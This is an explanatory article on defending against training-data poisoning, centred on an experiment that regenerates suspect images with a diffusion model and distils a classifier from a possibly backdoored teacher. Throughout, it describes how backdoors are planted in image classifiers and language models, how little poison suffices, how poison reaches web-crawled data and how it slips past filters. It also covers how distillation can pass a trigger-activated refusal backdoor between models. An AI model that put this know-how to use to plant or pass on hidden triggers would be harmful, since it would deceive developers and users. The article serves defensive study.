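# Defending against data poisoning without new data: synthetic variations and distillation

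## Poisoned training data and defending without new data

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training examples to change how a machine-learning model behaves. The risk arises because developers train on material they did not make, such as photographs and text from the web. A developer who suspects tampering would ideally replace the data with data from a trusted source, but often there is none. One family of defences therefore uses a generative model to produce a new version of every image or document in the existing data. The developer then trains a new model on those versions instead of the originals.

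Take a developer who wants a classifier that sorts photographs into ten kinds of animal. An attacker collects photographs of dogs, stamps a small white square in the corner of each, labels them "cat" and gets them into the training set. These are the poisoned samples. The other images are genuine, but the developer has no record of which are which, so the whole collection is a *suspect dataset*. In training, the classifier picks up the usual cues for cats and one more: a white square means "cat". Afterwards an ordinary dog still comes out as a dog, while a dog with a square comes out as a cat. That hidden behaviour is a *backdoor*, the square is its *trigger*, and "cat" is the *target class*. (Published experiments usually stamp images from every class except the target. Dogs stand in for all of them here.)

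In an early demonstration, *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a street-sign classifier that read a stop sign with a sticker on it as a speed-limit sign but lost less than 1% of its accuracy on unaltered images. Their attacker ran the training, while the weaker attacker considered here can change only the data. Even so, in the threat model of *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026), the defender does not know how many samples the attacker changed, which ones, the target class or the attack method.

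### Kinds of poisoning

Some poisoning attacks don't use a trigger. Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to label one particular photograph of a dog, Rex, as a cat. The attacker changes only the training set, not Rex's photograph. In one common technique, feature collision, the attacker slightly alters photographs of cats until the network represents them internally much as it represents Rex's. During training, the classifier learns a boundary for "cat" that includes the altered photographs, and Rex's falls inside it too. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classes this as targeted poisoning and calls it "notoriously challenging" to defend against.

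The altered cats in that attack have correct labels, which makes it a *clean-label attack*. The stamped dogs have wrong labels, which anyone who looks at them can see. Backdoor attacks can also be clean-label if the attacker puts the trigger on images that already belong to the target class. According to *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), these attacks typically require more complex optimisation and stronger assumptions about what the attacker knows. NIST adds that they usually need more poisoned samples, but considers them the more realistic threat because attackers often control files without controlling labels. For example, anyone can submit a program to a threat-intelligence platform, where antivirus software then assigns the label.

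Other attackers simply want a worse model. Shuffling labels at random will do it, though NIST notes that this may take a large percentage of poisoned samples and that the damage usually shows up in ordinary performance figures. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured the effect in language models by training matched pairs with and without poison. The damage followed roughly a power law,

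$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the training tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes) and $\Delta$ is the relative rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The exponent $a$ was not a whole number, and it drifted with model size and training time. Because they were after general decline, they used larger poisoned shares than backdoor studies do. People have tried this outside the laboratory too. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reported on a campaign that asks website owners to feed faulty code to AI companies' crawlers. How many have joined is unclear.

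### Measuring an attack

*Clean accuracy* is the share of untampered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. If the animal classifier gets 930 of 1,000 ordinary test photographs right, its clean accuracy is 93%. A successful backdoor barely changes clean accuracy, which is why *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) calls for an explicit backdoor measure as well.

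That measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of attack inputs that produce the attacker's result. Struppek, Hentschel and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Diffusion-Based Image Variations for Robust Training on Poisoned Data*, compute it in the usual way, under the name "attack accuracy". They remove the target class from the test set, add the trigger to the remaining images, and count how often the model predicts the target class. With 100 photographs of each animal, they would set aside the 100 cats and stamp the square on the other 900. If the classifier labels 855 of those as cats, the attack success rate is 95%. The cats are excluded because "cat" is the correct label for them even with the square. An unpoisoned classifier would also score slightly above zero because it mistakes a few other animals for cats, so a defence that lowers the rate to about 1% may have removed the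 attack's effect entirely. For an attack like the one on Rex, the rate is the share of attempts in which the chosen picture receives the attacker's label.

A defence can also reduce a model's accuracy. A fair way to measure this loss is to compare the defended model with the *clean-data baseline*, a model trained in the ordinary way on the same data without the poison. If the baseline reaches 94% accuracy and the defended model 90%, the defence has lowered accuracy by four percentage points.

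### How little poison is enough

Earlier studies of language models assumed that an attacker controls some percentage of the training data, commonly 0.1%, which is an enormous amount of text for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document opened with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary prose, continued with a trigger phrase and ended in several hundred random tokens. The intended backdoor would make a model write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish.

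The attack counted as a success if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise ended above 200 for models of every size, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents, the attack failed. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training data. The older assumption that an attacker needs 0.1% would have meant about 260 million tokens. Results were similar for fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

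The backdoor produced gibberish, a low-stakes behaviour, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether it survives the safety training that developers apply before release. Anthropic, which took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. It also points out that the main obstacle for attackers was getting their text into a training set at all.

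That looks feasible as well. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, simulated an attacker who posts comments on other people's web pages. They detected comments on 3.4% of crawled pages. About 72% of the planted comments survived the conversion of those pages to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the standard filters for language and quality. Multiplying these figures gives a 0.13% chance of success per page, so an attacker would need roughly 190,000 attempts to land 250 documents, which is within reach of automated posting. Some image collections have also been vulnerable because they are lists of web addresses. Han and colleagues recount earlier work showing that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the 400-million-image LAION collection by buying expired domains. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*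 (2026) puts the cost at about $60.

### Why inspection and filtering miss poison

The obvious defence is to have people inspect the data. For *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) hired 48 professional annotators from three labelling companies and gave each 1,000 images, a tenth of them poisoned. The annotators caught about 92% of images where only the label was wrong, and about 89% where the attacker had changed both image and label, as with the stamped dogs. When the attacker had altered the image but left a correct label, they missed more than 86%, compared with the roughly 90% they would have missed by marking images at random. They also flagged 9% of the clean images. The study used one dataset of very small images, and people might do better with larger ones.

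Zeng and colleagues tested five automated filters by having each pick the 1,000 images most likely to be clean, 100 from each class. Against one clean-label backdoor, a filter that ranks images by their distance from a reconstructed typical example chose 100 images from the attacked class, and all 100 were poisoned. Random selection would have picked about 90 clean ones. NIST explains that filtering works better when the attacker controls a fairly large part of the data, and works poorly against stealthy attacks. A more fundamental problem, according to a result NIST cites, is that a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural feature of the data without some assumption about the attack. If many cats in the collection happened to wear red collars, the classifier would learn the collar just as it learns the square, and nothing in the images would show which of the two was planted.

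Filtering can work. Zeng and colleagues' own method picked subsets with no poison under a wide range of attacks. But in *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) built a text poison that got past filters even when the filter had a full description of the attack. Unlike the 250-document attack, its strength depended on the percentage of the data that was poisoned.

Many defences assume a small collection of samples known to be clean. Among those Han and colleagues list, two require 100 images, three require 1,000, and one requires 20% of the training set, or 10,000 images on a common benchmark. Somebody has to check each image closely, because a quick look does not expose clean-label poison. Missing even one poisoned image can ruin a defence. One detector that Zeng and colleagues tested caught 99.95% of poisoned samples when its 100 reference images were all clean, but only 3%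 when one of them was poisoned.

Someone has to label any new data collected elsewhere, and Struppek and colleagues also mention privacy as a concern. Labeling photographs of dogs is tedious, while medical scans require a specialist's time and permission to use patients' records.

### The generator and the teacher

Regeneration rests on two tools. The first is a *generator*, which turns each sample into a *synthetic variation*: a new image or text with the same content in a different form. For text, the generator is a language model that paraphrases. For images it is often a diffusion model. To train one, its developers add random noise to ordinary images and train a network to take the noise out again. In the standard formulation, the noisy image at step $t$ is

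$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon ,$$

where $x_0$ is the original, $\epsilon$ is random noise, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ grows. The network receives $x_t$ and learns to estimate $\epsilon$. Once it can do that, it can start from pure noise and remove a little at a time until a picture is left.

Without guidance, the picture could be of anything. To get a variation of a given photograph, the developer guides the process with a numerical summary of the photograph's content that another network extracts. A spaniel on a lawn becomes a slightly different spaniel on a different lawn. The white square contributes little to the photograph's content, so it usually won't reappear. *Purification* is a gentler use of the same tool that tries to remove the tampering while staying close to the original image.

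The label is another matter. The new picture shows a dog with no square, and its label still says "cat". Wrong labels of this sort are *label noise*, and *knowledge distillation* is a way of softening their effect. The developer first trains one model, the teacher, on the suspect dataset, and then trains a second model, the student, to match the teacher's output probabilities. In the version that Struppek and colleagues use, the student minimises

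$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\Big(-\tau^2\sum_j p_j \log q_j\Big) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} ,$$

where $p_j$ and $q_j$ are the probabilities that teacher and student give to class $j$, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}$ is the ordinary penalty for disagreeing with the given label, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. The temperature $\tau$ flattens both sets of probabilities, so that the student also learns which wrong answers the teacher finds nearly right.

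The teacher probably contains the backdoor, but it can still help train the student because only the square triggers that backdoor. Given a dog without the square, the teacher predicts "dog", which pulls the student away from the false label. This fails if the generator reproduces the square, because the teacher then confidently predicts "cat" and the student learns the backdoor from it.

### What "no additional data" can mean

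Struppek and colleagues write that their method "requires no additional data at all". It needs no further labelled photographs, but it does need a public diffusion model that other people trained on a very large collection of outside images. Whether this counts as additional data depends on which of three meanings the phrase has.

In the strictest sense of "without new data", the defender uses only the suspect dataset. Zeng and colleagues' filter meets this standard because it trains only on that dataset. To meet it, a defence that regenerates the data would have to train its generator on the same dataset, including the stamped dogs, and the generator might learn to draw the square. Without outside information, such a defence depends on assumptions about the attack, for instance that poisoned samples are a minority.

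A looser meaning of "without new data" allows an outside pretrained model, which makes the defence depend heavily on data from elsewhere. A public image generator can redraw the stamped dogs because it has learned from many images of dogs without squares. The developer then has to trust whoever trained the generator, and researchers have shown that diffusion models can carry backdoors too. The generator is also less useful in specialised fields. Struppek and colleagues concede that medical images might require one with a deeper understanding of the domain.

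The loosest meaning also allows a trusted reference collection, as long as it is small or stays out of the final training set. For example, Han and colleagues' detector uses a network trained on a separate public dataset to compare every training image with a few that an expert has verified as clean or poisoned. In tests with triggerless attacks on one benchmark, it found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images while discarding less than 2% of the data. A defence can also rely on a trusted collection without being described that way. This happens when the developer chooses its settings by checking accuracy on images known to be clean, even if the student never trains on them.

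## The image-variation experiment: synthetic copies and a distilled student

Struppek and colleagues at the Technical University of Darmstadt presented their defence in 2023 at a workshop on backdoors at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. Earlier defences that used knowledge distillation against backdoors needed extra clean data, most of it labelled. The Darmstadt group replaced that data with synthetic variations of the suspect images. Their experiment is small, with one kind of classifier, two datasets and two families of trigger, but the appendix reports runs with and without distillation, which show when a poisoned teacher helps and when it does harm.

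### From the suspect dataset to the student

The developer first trains the teacher on the suspect dataset with no defence. The teacher will probably learn the backdoor, but it also learns from real photographs what dogs and cats look like.

Then the developer makes one synthetic variation of every image. The experiment used Versatile Diffusion, a public model introduced in *Versatile Diffusion* (2022). It starts each variation from pure noise and is guided by a numerical description of the original photograph, which is its only information about the original. The description comes from CLIP, a separate network trained to match images with captions. Other tools for redrawing an image start from a partly noised copy of the original, which tends to preserve small details of shape and colour, such as a white square in the corner.

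In a supplement to the version published a year later, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023) explain that this description consists of 257 lists of 768 numbers. One list describes the whole image, and each of the other 256 corresponds to a small patch. On an image 224 pixels wide, a patch covers about 14 by 14 pixels, so a 9-by-9-pixel square in the corner fits inside one patch. The generator gets no class label or caption, so it never receives the word "cat". It produces a dog because CLIP's description is of a dog.

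Struppek and colleagues ran 50 denoising steps per image and shrank the results from 512 to 224 pixels across. Each image took slightly less than a second, so a million images would take one processor about eleven days. The researchers also suggest that such synthetic datasets could replace private originals, but they did not test this.

The defense depends on the images used to train the generator. The makers of Versatile Diffusion started from the weights of Stable Diffusion, another public image generator, and continued training on two collections of captioned web images, Laion2B-en and COYO-700M. Laion2B-en comes from the same project as the LAION collection in which an attacker could have taken control of some images by buying expired domains. A tampered generator would defeat the purpose, because, as *Data-Chain Backdoor* (2025) describes, a diffusion model trained on poisoned images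 can pass its backdoor to classifiers that learn from its output.

Generated images often have different colours from the originals, perhaps a warmer cast or stronger contrast, and a student trained on them may do worse on real photographs. Struppek and colleagues therefore adjust every variation to match its original:

$$s' = \mu_x + \sigma_x\,\frac{s-\mu_s}{\sigma_s}.$$

Here $s$ is a pixel value in the synthetic variation and $s'$ is its adjusted value. The pixel values have mean $\mu_s$ and standard deviation $\sigma_s$ in the variation, and $\mu_x$ and $\sigma_x$ in the original. Suppose the variation has a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 60, and the original has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 40. A pixel value of 150 in the variation is half a standard deviation above the mean, so its adjusted value is $100 + 0.5\times 40 = 120$.

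Colour matching copies a little information back from an image that may be poisoned. This hardly matters for a corner square, which covers 81 of 50,176 pixels and so can shift the average by less than half a brightness level out of 255. A pattern spread over the whole image can shift it more. Struppek and colleagues report no run without colour matching, so its effect on the backdoor is unknown.

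Finally, the developer trains the student from scratch on the adjusted variations. Every variation keeps the label of its original, including the false ones.

### How the teacher outweighs a wrong label

With a weight of 0.5 and a temperature of 5, as in the experiment, the distillation loss has one half for agreeing with the teacher and one for agreeing with the label:

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.5\Big(-5^2\sum_j p_j\log q_j\Big)+0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}},\qquad p_j=\frac{e^{v_j/5}}{\sum_k e^{v_k/5}},\qquad q_j=\frac{e^{z_j/5}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/5}}.$$

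The $v_j$ are the teacher's logits and the $z_j$ are the student's. Logits are the raw scores a network computes for each class before turning them into probabilities. The label half uses ordinary probabilities, at temperature 1.

For example, the variation of a stamped dog has lost its square but kept the label "cat". With only three classes for simplicity, the teacher's logits might be 10 for "dog", 5 for "cat" and 0 for "other". At temperature 1, the teacher would assign "dog" a probability of 0.993. A temperature of 5 divides the logits by 5, giving 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

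Now let the student begin with equal logits, so that it gives each class a probability of one third. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, derived the gradient of the teacher half before scaling: $(q_j-p_j)/\tau$ for each student logit, where $\tau$ is the temperature. Multiplying by $\tau^2$ leaves $\tau(q_j-p_j)$. The gradient of the label half is the student's probability minus 1 for the labelled class, and simply the student's probability for the others. Training moves each logit against its gradient, so the push on logit $j$ is

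$$0.5\times 5\,(p_j-q_j)+0.5\,(y_j-q_j),$$

with $y_j$ equal to 1 for "cat" and 0 otherwise. (At this starting point $q_j$ is one third at either temperature.)

| | Dog | Cat | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's logit | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Teacher's probability at temperature 5 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Push from the teacher | +0.83 | −0.22 | −0.61 |
| Push from the label | −0.17 | +0.33 | −0.17 |
| Total push | +0.66 | +0.11 | −0.77 |

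Both "dog" and "cat" go up, but "dog" goes up six times as fast, so the student learns to call the picture a dog even though the label is wrong.

The teacher outweighs the label here largely because of the temperature. At temperature 1, the teacher's 99.3% for "dog" would be almost as high as the label's 100% for "cat", and with equal weights both logits would rise at about the same speed. The factor $\tau^2$ also matters. Hinton and colleagues introduced it because the teacher's gradients shrink roughly with $1/\tau^2$ as the temperature rises. Without it, the teacher's push towards "dog" would fall from 0.83 to 0.03, and the label's push towards "cat" would be stronger.

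The correction is incomplete even in this favourable case. If the student trained on this single picture until the two halves balanced, it would settle at about 77% "dog" and 23% "cat". Hinton and colleagues got their best results with a considerably lower weight on the labels, even though their labels were correct. The case for a low weight looks stronger when some labels are known to be suspect. Struppek and colleagues kept the weights equal and say that weight and temperature made little difference, but they give no figures.

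They also used distillation because the generator sometimes draws something other than what was in the photograph, even when the photograph isn't poisoned. A genuine picture of a cat may come back looking more like a fox, still with the label "cat". A teacher that has seen real cats and foxes can soften that error too.

### Triggers and datasets

Struppek and colleagues used ResNet-101, a standard image classifier with 101 layers, as both teacher and student. They used two datasets, ImageNette, which contains ten classes from the large ImageNet collection, and ImageNet-100, which contains 100 classes they selected at random. They poisoned 10% of the training images in ImageNette and 1% in ImageNet-100. They took these images from every class except the target and relabeled them all as the target class.

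Those percentages are of the whole dataset, and the poisoned share of the target class is much larger. In a dataset with ten equal classes, a tenth of the images are cats. If the attacker relabels another tenth as "cat", about half of the images with that label show something else. The share is also about half when 1% of a dataset with 100 equal classes is poisoned.

Three of the five triggers were 9-by-9-pixel squares in the bottom right corner: one white, one black and one a black-and-white checkerboard. The other two covered the whole image. For these, the researchers blended photographs with a fixed pattern, either random noise at 10% strength or a picture of the cartoon character Hello Kitty at 5%. With all five triggers, the poisoned images had wrong labels. The experiment did not include clean-label attacks or attacks without a trigger. Struppek and colleagues expect less visible triggers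 to be easier to remove, because nothing would lead the generator to reproduce them, but they did not test this.

For each trigger, the experiment compared ordinary training on the poisoned images, training on the variations alone, and training on the variations with distillation. Each cell in the table below gives the clean accuracy followed by the attack success rate, both in per cent.

| Dataset and trigger | Ordinary training | Variations alone | Variations with distillation |
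|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette, no poison | 82.8 / – | 74.6 / – | 81.1 / – |
| Checkerboard square | 80.3 / 99.9 | 66.3 / 10.6 | 79.1 / 1.1 |
| White square | 80.7 / 92.0 | 65.7 / 8.3 | 80.2 / 1.4 |
| Black square | 80.5 / 95.7 | 68.1 / 23.7 | 79.8 / 1.5 |
| Blended noise | 80.9 / 96.9 | 80.0 / 10.9 | 80.0 / 3.1 |
| Blended Hello Kitty | 80.8 / 85.4 | 70.5 / 4.1 | 79.5 / 18.8 |
| ImageNet-100, no poison | 74.3 or 74.7 / – | 54.0 / – | 72.6 / – |
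| Checkerboard square | 74.3 / 99.9 | 53.2 / 1.3 | 71.5 / 0.4 |
| White square | 75.3 / 95.9 | 52.5 / 62.9 | 72.3 / 0.4 |
| Black square | 74.2 / 94.4 | 54.0 / 67.8 | 71.3 / 0.7 |
| Blended noise | 75.4 / 91.1 | 53.8 / 16.1 | 72.7 / 4.0 |
| Blended Hello Kitty | 74.5 / 80.0 | 53.5 / 1.9 | 72.2 / 84.3 |

Distillation essentially eliminates the effect of the square triggers. An unpoisoned ten-class classifier with 81% accuracy would pick the target class about 2% of the time if it spread its mistakes evenly, so ordinary errors can account for the observed rates of 1.1% to 1.5%. With 100 classes, the same estimate gives about 0.3%, close to the 0.4% to 0.7% in the table. The noise pattern ends up at 3% to 4%, so its backdoor effect is small but probably not zero. Distillation is less effective against the Hello Kitty trigger on both datasets.

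Struppek and colleagues put the cost on ImageNette at a single percentage point of clean accuracy. That compares each student with a model trained on the same poisoned images. Against the clean-data baseline of 82.8%, the five students lose between 2.6 and 3.6 points. (How much of this comes from the copies and how much from the poison is a separate question.)

All the runs used the same random seed, so every figure comes from a single training run, and differences of about a point probably mean little. On ImageNet-100, for example, two of the models trained on poisoned images have higher clean accuracy than the model trained on clean ones. The paper also has small inconsistencies. It gives the clean-data baseline for ImageNet-100 as 74.32% in one table and 74.74% in another. For blended noise on ImageNette, it reports a clean accuracy of 79.97% both with and without distillation, although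 distillation adds 9 to 14 points for every other trigger on that dataset. This is probably a copying error, and the figure for variations alone is the suspicious one. None of this threatens the main result, since a fall from 99.9% to 1.1% is far outside that kind of noise.

### What regeneration and distillation each contribute

Training on variations alone lowers clean accuracy even without poison, from 82.8% to 74.6% on ImageNette and from about 74% to 54% on ImageNet-100. Distillation recovers most of the loss, raising accuracy to 81.1% and 72.6%, respectively. Since these runs contain no false labels from an attacker, the teacher is compensating for the generator's imperfect copies.

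With training on variations alone, poison lowers accuracy further on ImageNette, to between 66% and 70% excluding the suspicious figure, but barely changes it on ImageNet-100. This difference is consistent with the amount of label noise, since ImageNette had ten times the share of false labels. Distillation brings accuracy on ImageNette back to about 80%, roughly in line with the worked example.

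Regeneration can leave a surprising amount of the backdoor intact. On ImageNet-100, students trained on variations alone still predicted the target class for 63% of images with the white square and 68% with the black square. Some trace of the squares must have remained in the variations, consistent enough for students to associate it with the target class. Distillation cut these rates to 0.4% and 0.7%, probably because the teacher had learned to react to a sharp square in a fixed corner, and a smudged version didn't trigger the backdoor. The teacher kept predicting the true class, and the student learned to do the same. For these triggers, distillation therefore removed most of the backdoor that survived regeneration, as well as helping to recover lost accuracy.

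The researchers also trained students by distillation without the generator, using the original poisoned images altered only by strong augmentation: random changes in brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, rotation by up to 20 degrees, small shifts and rescaling, and mirroring. This takes much less compute than using a diffusion model, and it trains the students on real photographs.

| Trigger on ImageNette | Augmentation with distillation | Variations with distillation |
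|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard square | 80.6 / 2.7 | 79.1 / 1.1 |
| White square | 81.8 / 2.6 | 80.2 / 1.4 |
| Black square | 81.4 / 63.7 | 79.8 / 1.5 |
| Blended noise | 81.6 / 94.4 | 80.0 / 3.1 |
| Blended Hello Kitty | 82.6 / 68.0 | 79.5 / 18.8 |

Clean accuracy is 1.5 to 3.1 points higher with augmentation, and for two of the squares the attack success rate is almost as low. Struppek and colleagues warn that these low rates may be misleading, because rotating and shifting an image destroys a trigger that always sits in the same corner. Regeneration is worthwhile against triggers like noise spread over the whole image, which keeps a 94% success rate under augmentation. The trigger is still in the augmented picture, so the teacher's prediction and the false label reinforce each other.

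### Size and colour of the trigger

Bigger squares were no harder to remove. When the researchers enlarged the checkerboard from 9 to 25 pixels across, which multiplies its area by almost eight, attack success after distillation stayed between 0.7% and 1.1%. They mention sizes from 3 to 27 pixels but report results only for 9 to 25.

Colour made a large difference. In further runs on ImageNette, Struppek and colleagues replaced the black and white squares with yellow, red and blue ones, and with checkerboards in pairs of those colours. Ordinary training on these images gave attack success rates above 99% in every case.

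| Trigger on ImageNette | Attack success, variations alone | Attack success, with distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow square | 96.8% | 1.4% |
| Red square | 98.9% | 24.1% |
| Blue square | 98.6% | 97.5% |
| Yellow and red checkerboard | 31.6% | 1.4% |
| Yellow and blue checkerboard | 7.8% | 1.1% |
| Red and blue checkerboard | 91.9% | 1.3% |

The blue square survived the whole defence almost intact. A developer who followed every step would have ended up with a student that has 80% clean accuracy and gives the attacker's intended output on 97.5% of triggered images.

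According to the paper, the diffusion model tends to put patches like the red and blue ones into its variations because they are striking. Xu and colleagues analysed CLIP's descriptions of image patches and found that the strongest components carried style, including colour, while the weaker ones carried objects and their positions. So a generator that follows such a description may well keep a vivid colour but lose the exact shape that went with it. Nobody has tested whether this explains the backdoor results.

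Striking colours explain only why the triggers survived regeneration, not why distillation removed some of them. The yellow square survived regeneration nearly as well as the blue one, with 96.8% attack success for variations alone, and so did the red and blue checkerboard. Distillation then removed the yellow square and the checkerboard but not the blue square, so something about the teacher must differ between these cases.

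### How distillation can restore a backdoor

The Hello Kitty attack on ImageNet-100 gives the clearest hint of what that might be. It succeeded on 1.9% of images with variations alone, but on 84.3% with distillation, which is slightly more than with no defence.

Struppek and colleagues again attribute this to the generator. The Hello Kitty pattern covers every pixel, and its variations frequently contain pink areas or patches of flowers, which "may act as new backdoor triggers". But if these features were enough by themselves, the student trained on variations alone should also have learned the backdoor, because it saw the same pictures with the same false labels. Instead, the backdoor appeared only when the teacher was used in training.

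The most plausible explanation is that the traces trigger the teacher's backdoor. This is an inference from the pattern of results, and Struppek and colleagues do not make it. The teacher had learned to detect a pattern blended in at only 5% strength, so it may well react to a few pink patches in a variation. The student would then learn the backdoor from the teacher's predictions.

The earlier arithmetic shows how this reverses the defence. If the teacher's logits are swapped, so that the dog with traces of the trigger gets 5 for "dog" and 10 for "cat", the teacher pushes the student's logit for "cat" up by 0.83, and the false label adds 0.33. Both also push "dog" down, so no part of the loss favours the right answer. The temperature that made the teacher's push stronger than the label's now makes the teacher the larger source of error.

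The other results fit this explanation. On ImageNette, distillation also raised the success rate of the Hello Kitty attack, but by less, from 4.1% to 18.8%. The coloured-square results would fit if the teacher reacted to the blue traces and some of the red ones but ignored the yellow. Developers could check this by running the teacher on variations of known poisoned images and counting how often it predicts the target class. The paper doesn't report this count, and with one seed per setting, it's also unclear how often the 84% result would recur.

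Experiments by other groups make the mechanism more credible. As a control for a new attack, Lee, Kim and colleagues (*Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, 2026) trained poisoned teachers on the full ImageNet collection and distilled them into smaller students using only clean images. For a corner patch like the white square, attack success fell from 99.1% in the teacher to 0.1% in the student. For a blended pattern, it fell from 99.9% to 0.1%, and for two other artificial triggers, it was below 1% in the student. The teachers still had their backdoors, but none of the students' training images activated them.

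That result was not guaranteed, because distillation can teach a student about things it has never seen. Hinton and colleagues removed every picture of the digit 3 from a student's training images. The student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, after the researchers corrected its tendency to predict that class too rarely. It had learned about 3s from the small probabilities that the teacher assigned to "3" for images of other digits. The artificial triggers in the experiment by Lee and colleagues evidently left no comparable trace in the teacher's predictions for clean images.

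Distillation can pass an attack from teacher to student when the images are artificial. In *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2023) studied the case where developers have a teacher but none of its training data. They used CIFAR-10, a benchmark of very small photographs in ten classes, and poisoned a teacher with a grid pattern in the corner of images. The attack success rate was 4.3% for a student distilled from this teacher on clean photographs and 96.9% for one distilled on images from a generator.

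Unlike Versatile Diffusion, which doesn't use the teacher at all, this generator searched for images on which teacher and student disagreed most. A backdoor that only the teacher has causes a large disagreement, so the search could lead straight to something like the trigger. But Hong and colleagues also tried images produced without the teacher, which were small patches cut from one large photograph. Nobody had added a trigger to them, and the grid backdoor still reached 99.6% in the student. They conclude that a poisoned teacher's predictions alone can pass on a backdoor. Synthetic variations are somewhere between these patches and real photographs, since they look natural but the teacher hasn't trained on images quite like them.

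Only some triggers passed to the student in this way. With the disagreement-seeking generator, three of the ten triggers had success rates above 90%, while several that spread thinly over the whole image had rates close to zero. In the Darmstadt result, by contrast, a whole-image pattern caused the worst failure on ImageNet-100, so the type of trigger alone doesn't determine the risk. The risk seems to depend on whether the images used for distillation happen to contain something that the teacher responds to as if it were the trigger.

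*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion for language models. The researchers trained teachers to refuse any request containing a trigger, then distilled them into students that saw no examples of the backdoor. The most effective trigger combined "name", "difference" and "many", words that are each common in ordinary text. Students trained on text written by the teacher refused triggered requests at most 3% of the time. Those trained to match the teacher's full output probabilities on ordinary instructions refused between 19% and 85.5% of the time, depending on the model.

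A plausible explanation is that one or two of the trigger words raise the teacher's probability of refusing without making it refuse. The written answer then looks normal, but a student that matches the teacher's probabilities learns the increase. Something similar may have happened with Hello Kitty, where a faint pink patch could raise the teacher's probability for "cat" in many pictures. The student would learn from each of these small increases, which a label can't show because it can only be right or wrong.

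### Checking or replacing the teacher

To keep the teacher from reintroducing a backdoor, a developer might check its predictions before passing them to the student. Hong and colleagues built a check that needs no clean data. It shuffles the channels in the last few layers of a copy of the teacher. This usually ruins a genuine prediction, such as recognising a real dog, because it depends on many channels working together. A prediction based on a backdoor often survives, because backdoors tend to rely on a few strongly activated channels. If the shuffled copy gives an image the same label as the teacher did, the method treats the image as suspicious and either steers the generator away from such images or gives them less weight.

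Shuffling sometimes fails, so Hong and colleagues also search late in training for a single pattern that changes most of the student's predictions, and train the student to ignore it. Together, the two steps cut the grid trigger's success rate from 96.9% to 0.7%, while clean accuracy fell from 71.9% to 68.3%. They were less effective against a faint watermark over the whole image, cutting its success rate from 93.9% to 22.5%. Struppek and colleagues included no such check. It would be a natural addition for a blue square or Hello Kitty trigger, but it would have to work on variations from a diffusion model, and nobody has tried that.

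The alternative is to take guidance from a model that has never seen the suspect dataset, but a clean teacher doesn't guarantee a clean student. The 2025 paper *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* describes an attack that adds images containing a trigger, manipulated so that even a clean teacher assigns them to the target class. The student learns to connect the trigger with that class, while the teacher stays free of any backdoor. The attack worked with 10% poisoned images. Regenerating the images first might remove the manipulations, but the experiment did not test this.

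Binyan Xu, Fan Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation*, used a public CLIP model as the teacher and did not regenerate the images. CLIP first helps sort the images into a probably clean group and a probably poisoned one. The developer then retrains the classifier on both groups, using CLIP's output as a guide. Across four datasets and eleven attacks, including clean-label ones, attack success fell below 1% and clean accuracy dropped by at most 0.3 points. The defence worked even when CLIP itself had a backdoor.

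These figures are better than the Darmstadt group's, though they come from different datasets and attacks. The CLIP-guided defence uses CLIP, an outside model, to judge labels, while Struppek and colleagues rely on the suspect dataset for this. Their defence also depends on CLIP, since Versatile Diffusion uses it to describe every photograph, so the difference in outside help is fairly small. But classifying a photograph is harder than describing it well enough to redraw it, and CLIP may not be able to recognise the classes at all in a dataset of rare skin conditions or machine parts.

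## Experiments that clean images with generative models

Purification starts from the original picture, whereas the Darmstadt defence generates a new one from a description of it. The developer adds enough random noise to obscure the trigger, and a diffusion model then removes the noise. If the picture shows a dog, enough of it remains visible through the noise for the model to restore the same dog in the same pose. The trigger survives if the developer adds too little noise, but too much erases the dog as well.

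### How much noise to add

Diffusion models commonly use a noise schedule of 1,000 steps. After 75 steps of the usual schedule, an image keeps about 97% of its contrast, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 31 brightness levels out of 255. After 150 steps, the image keeps 89% of its contrast and the noise reaches about 59 levels. Many clean-label attacks change each pixel by at most 8 or 16 levels, which is less than the standard deviation of the noise after 75 steps.

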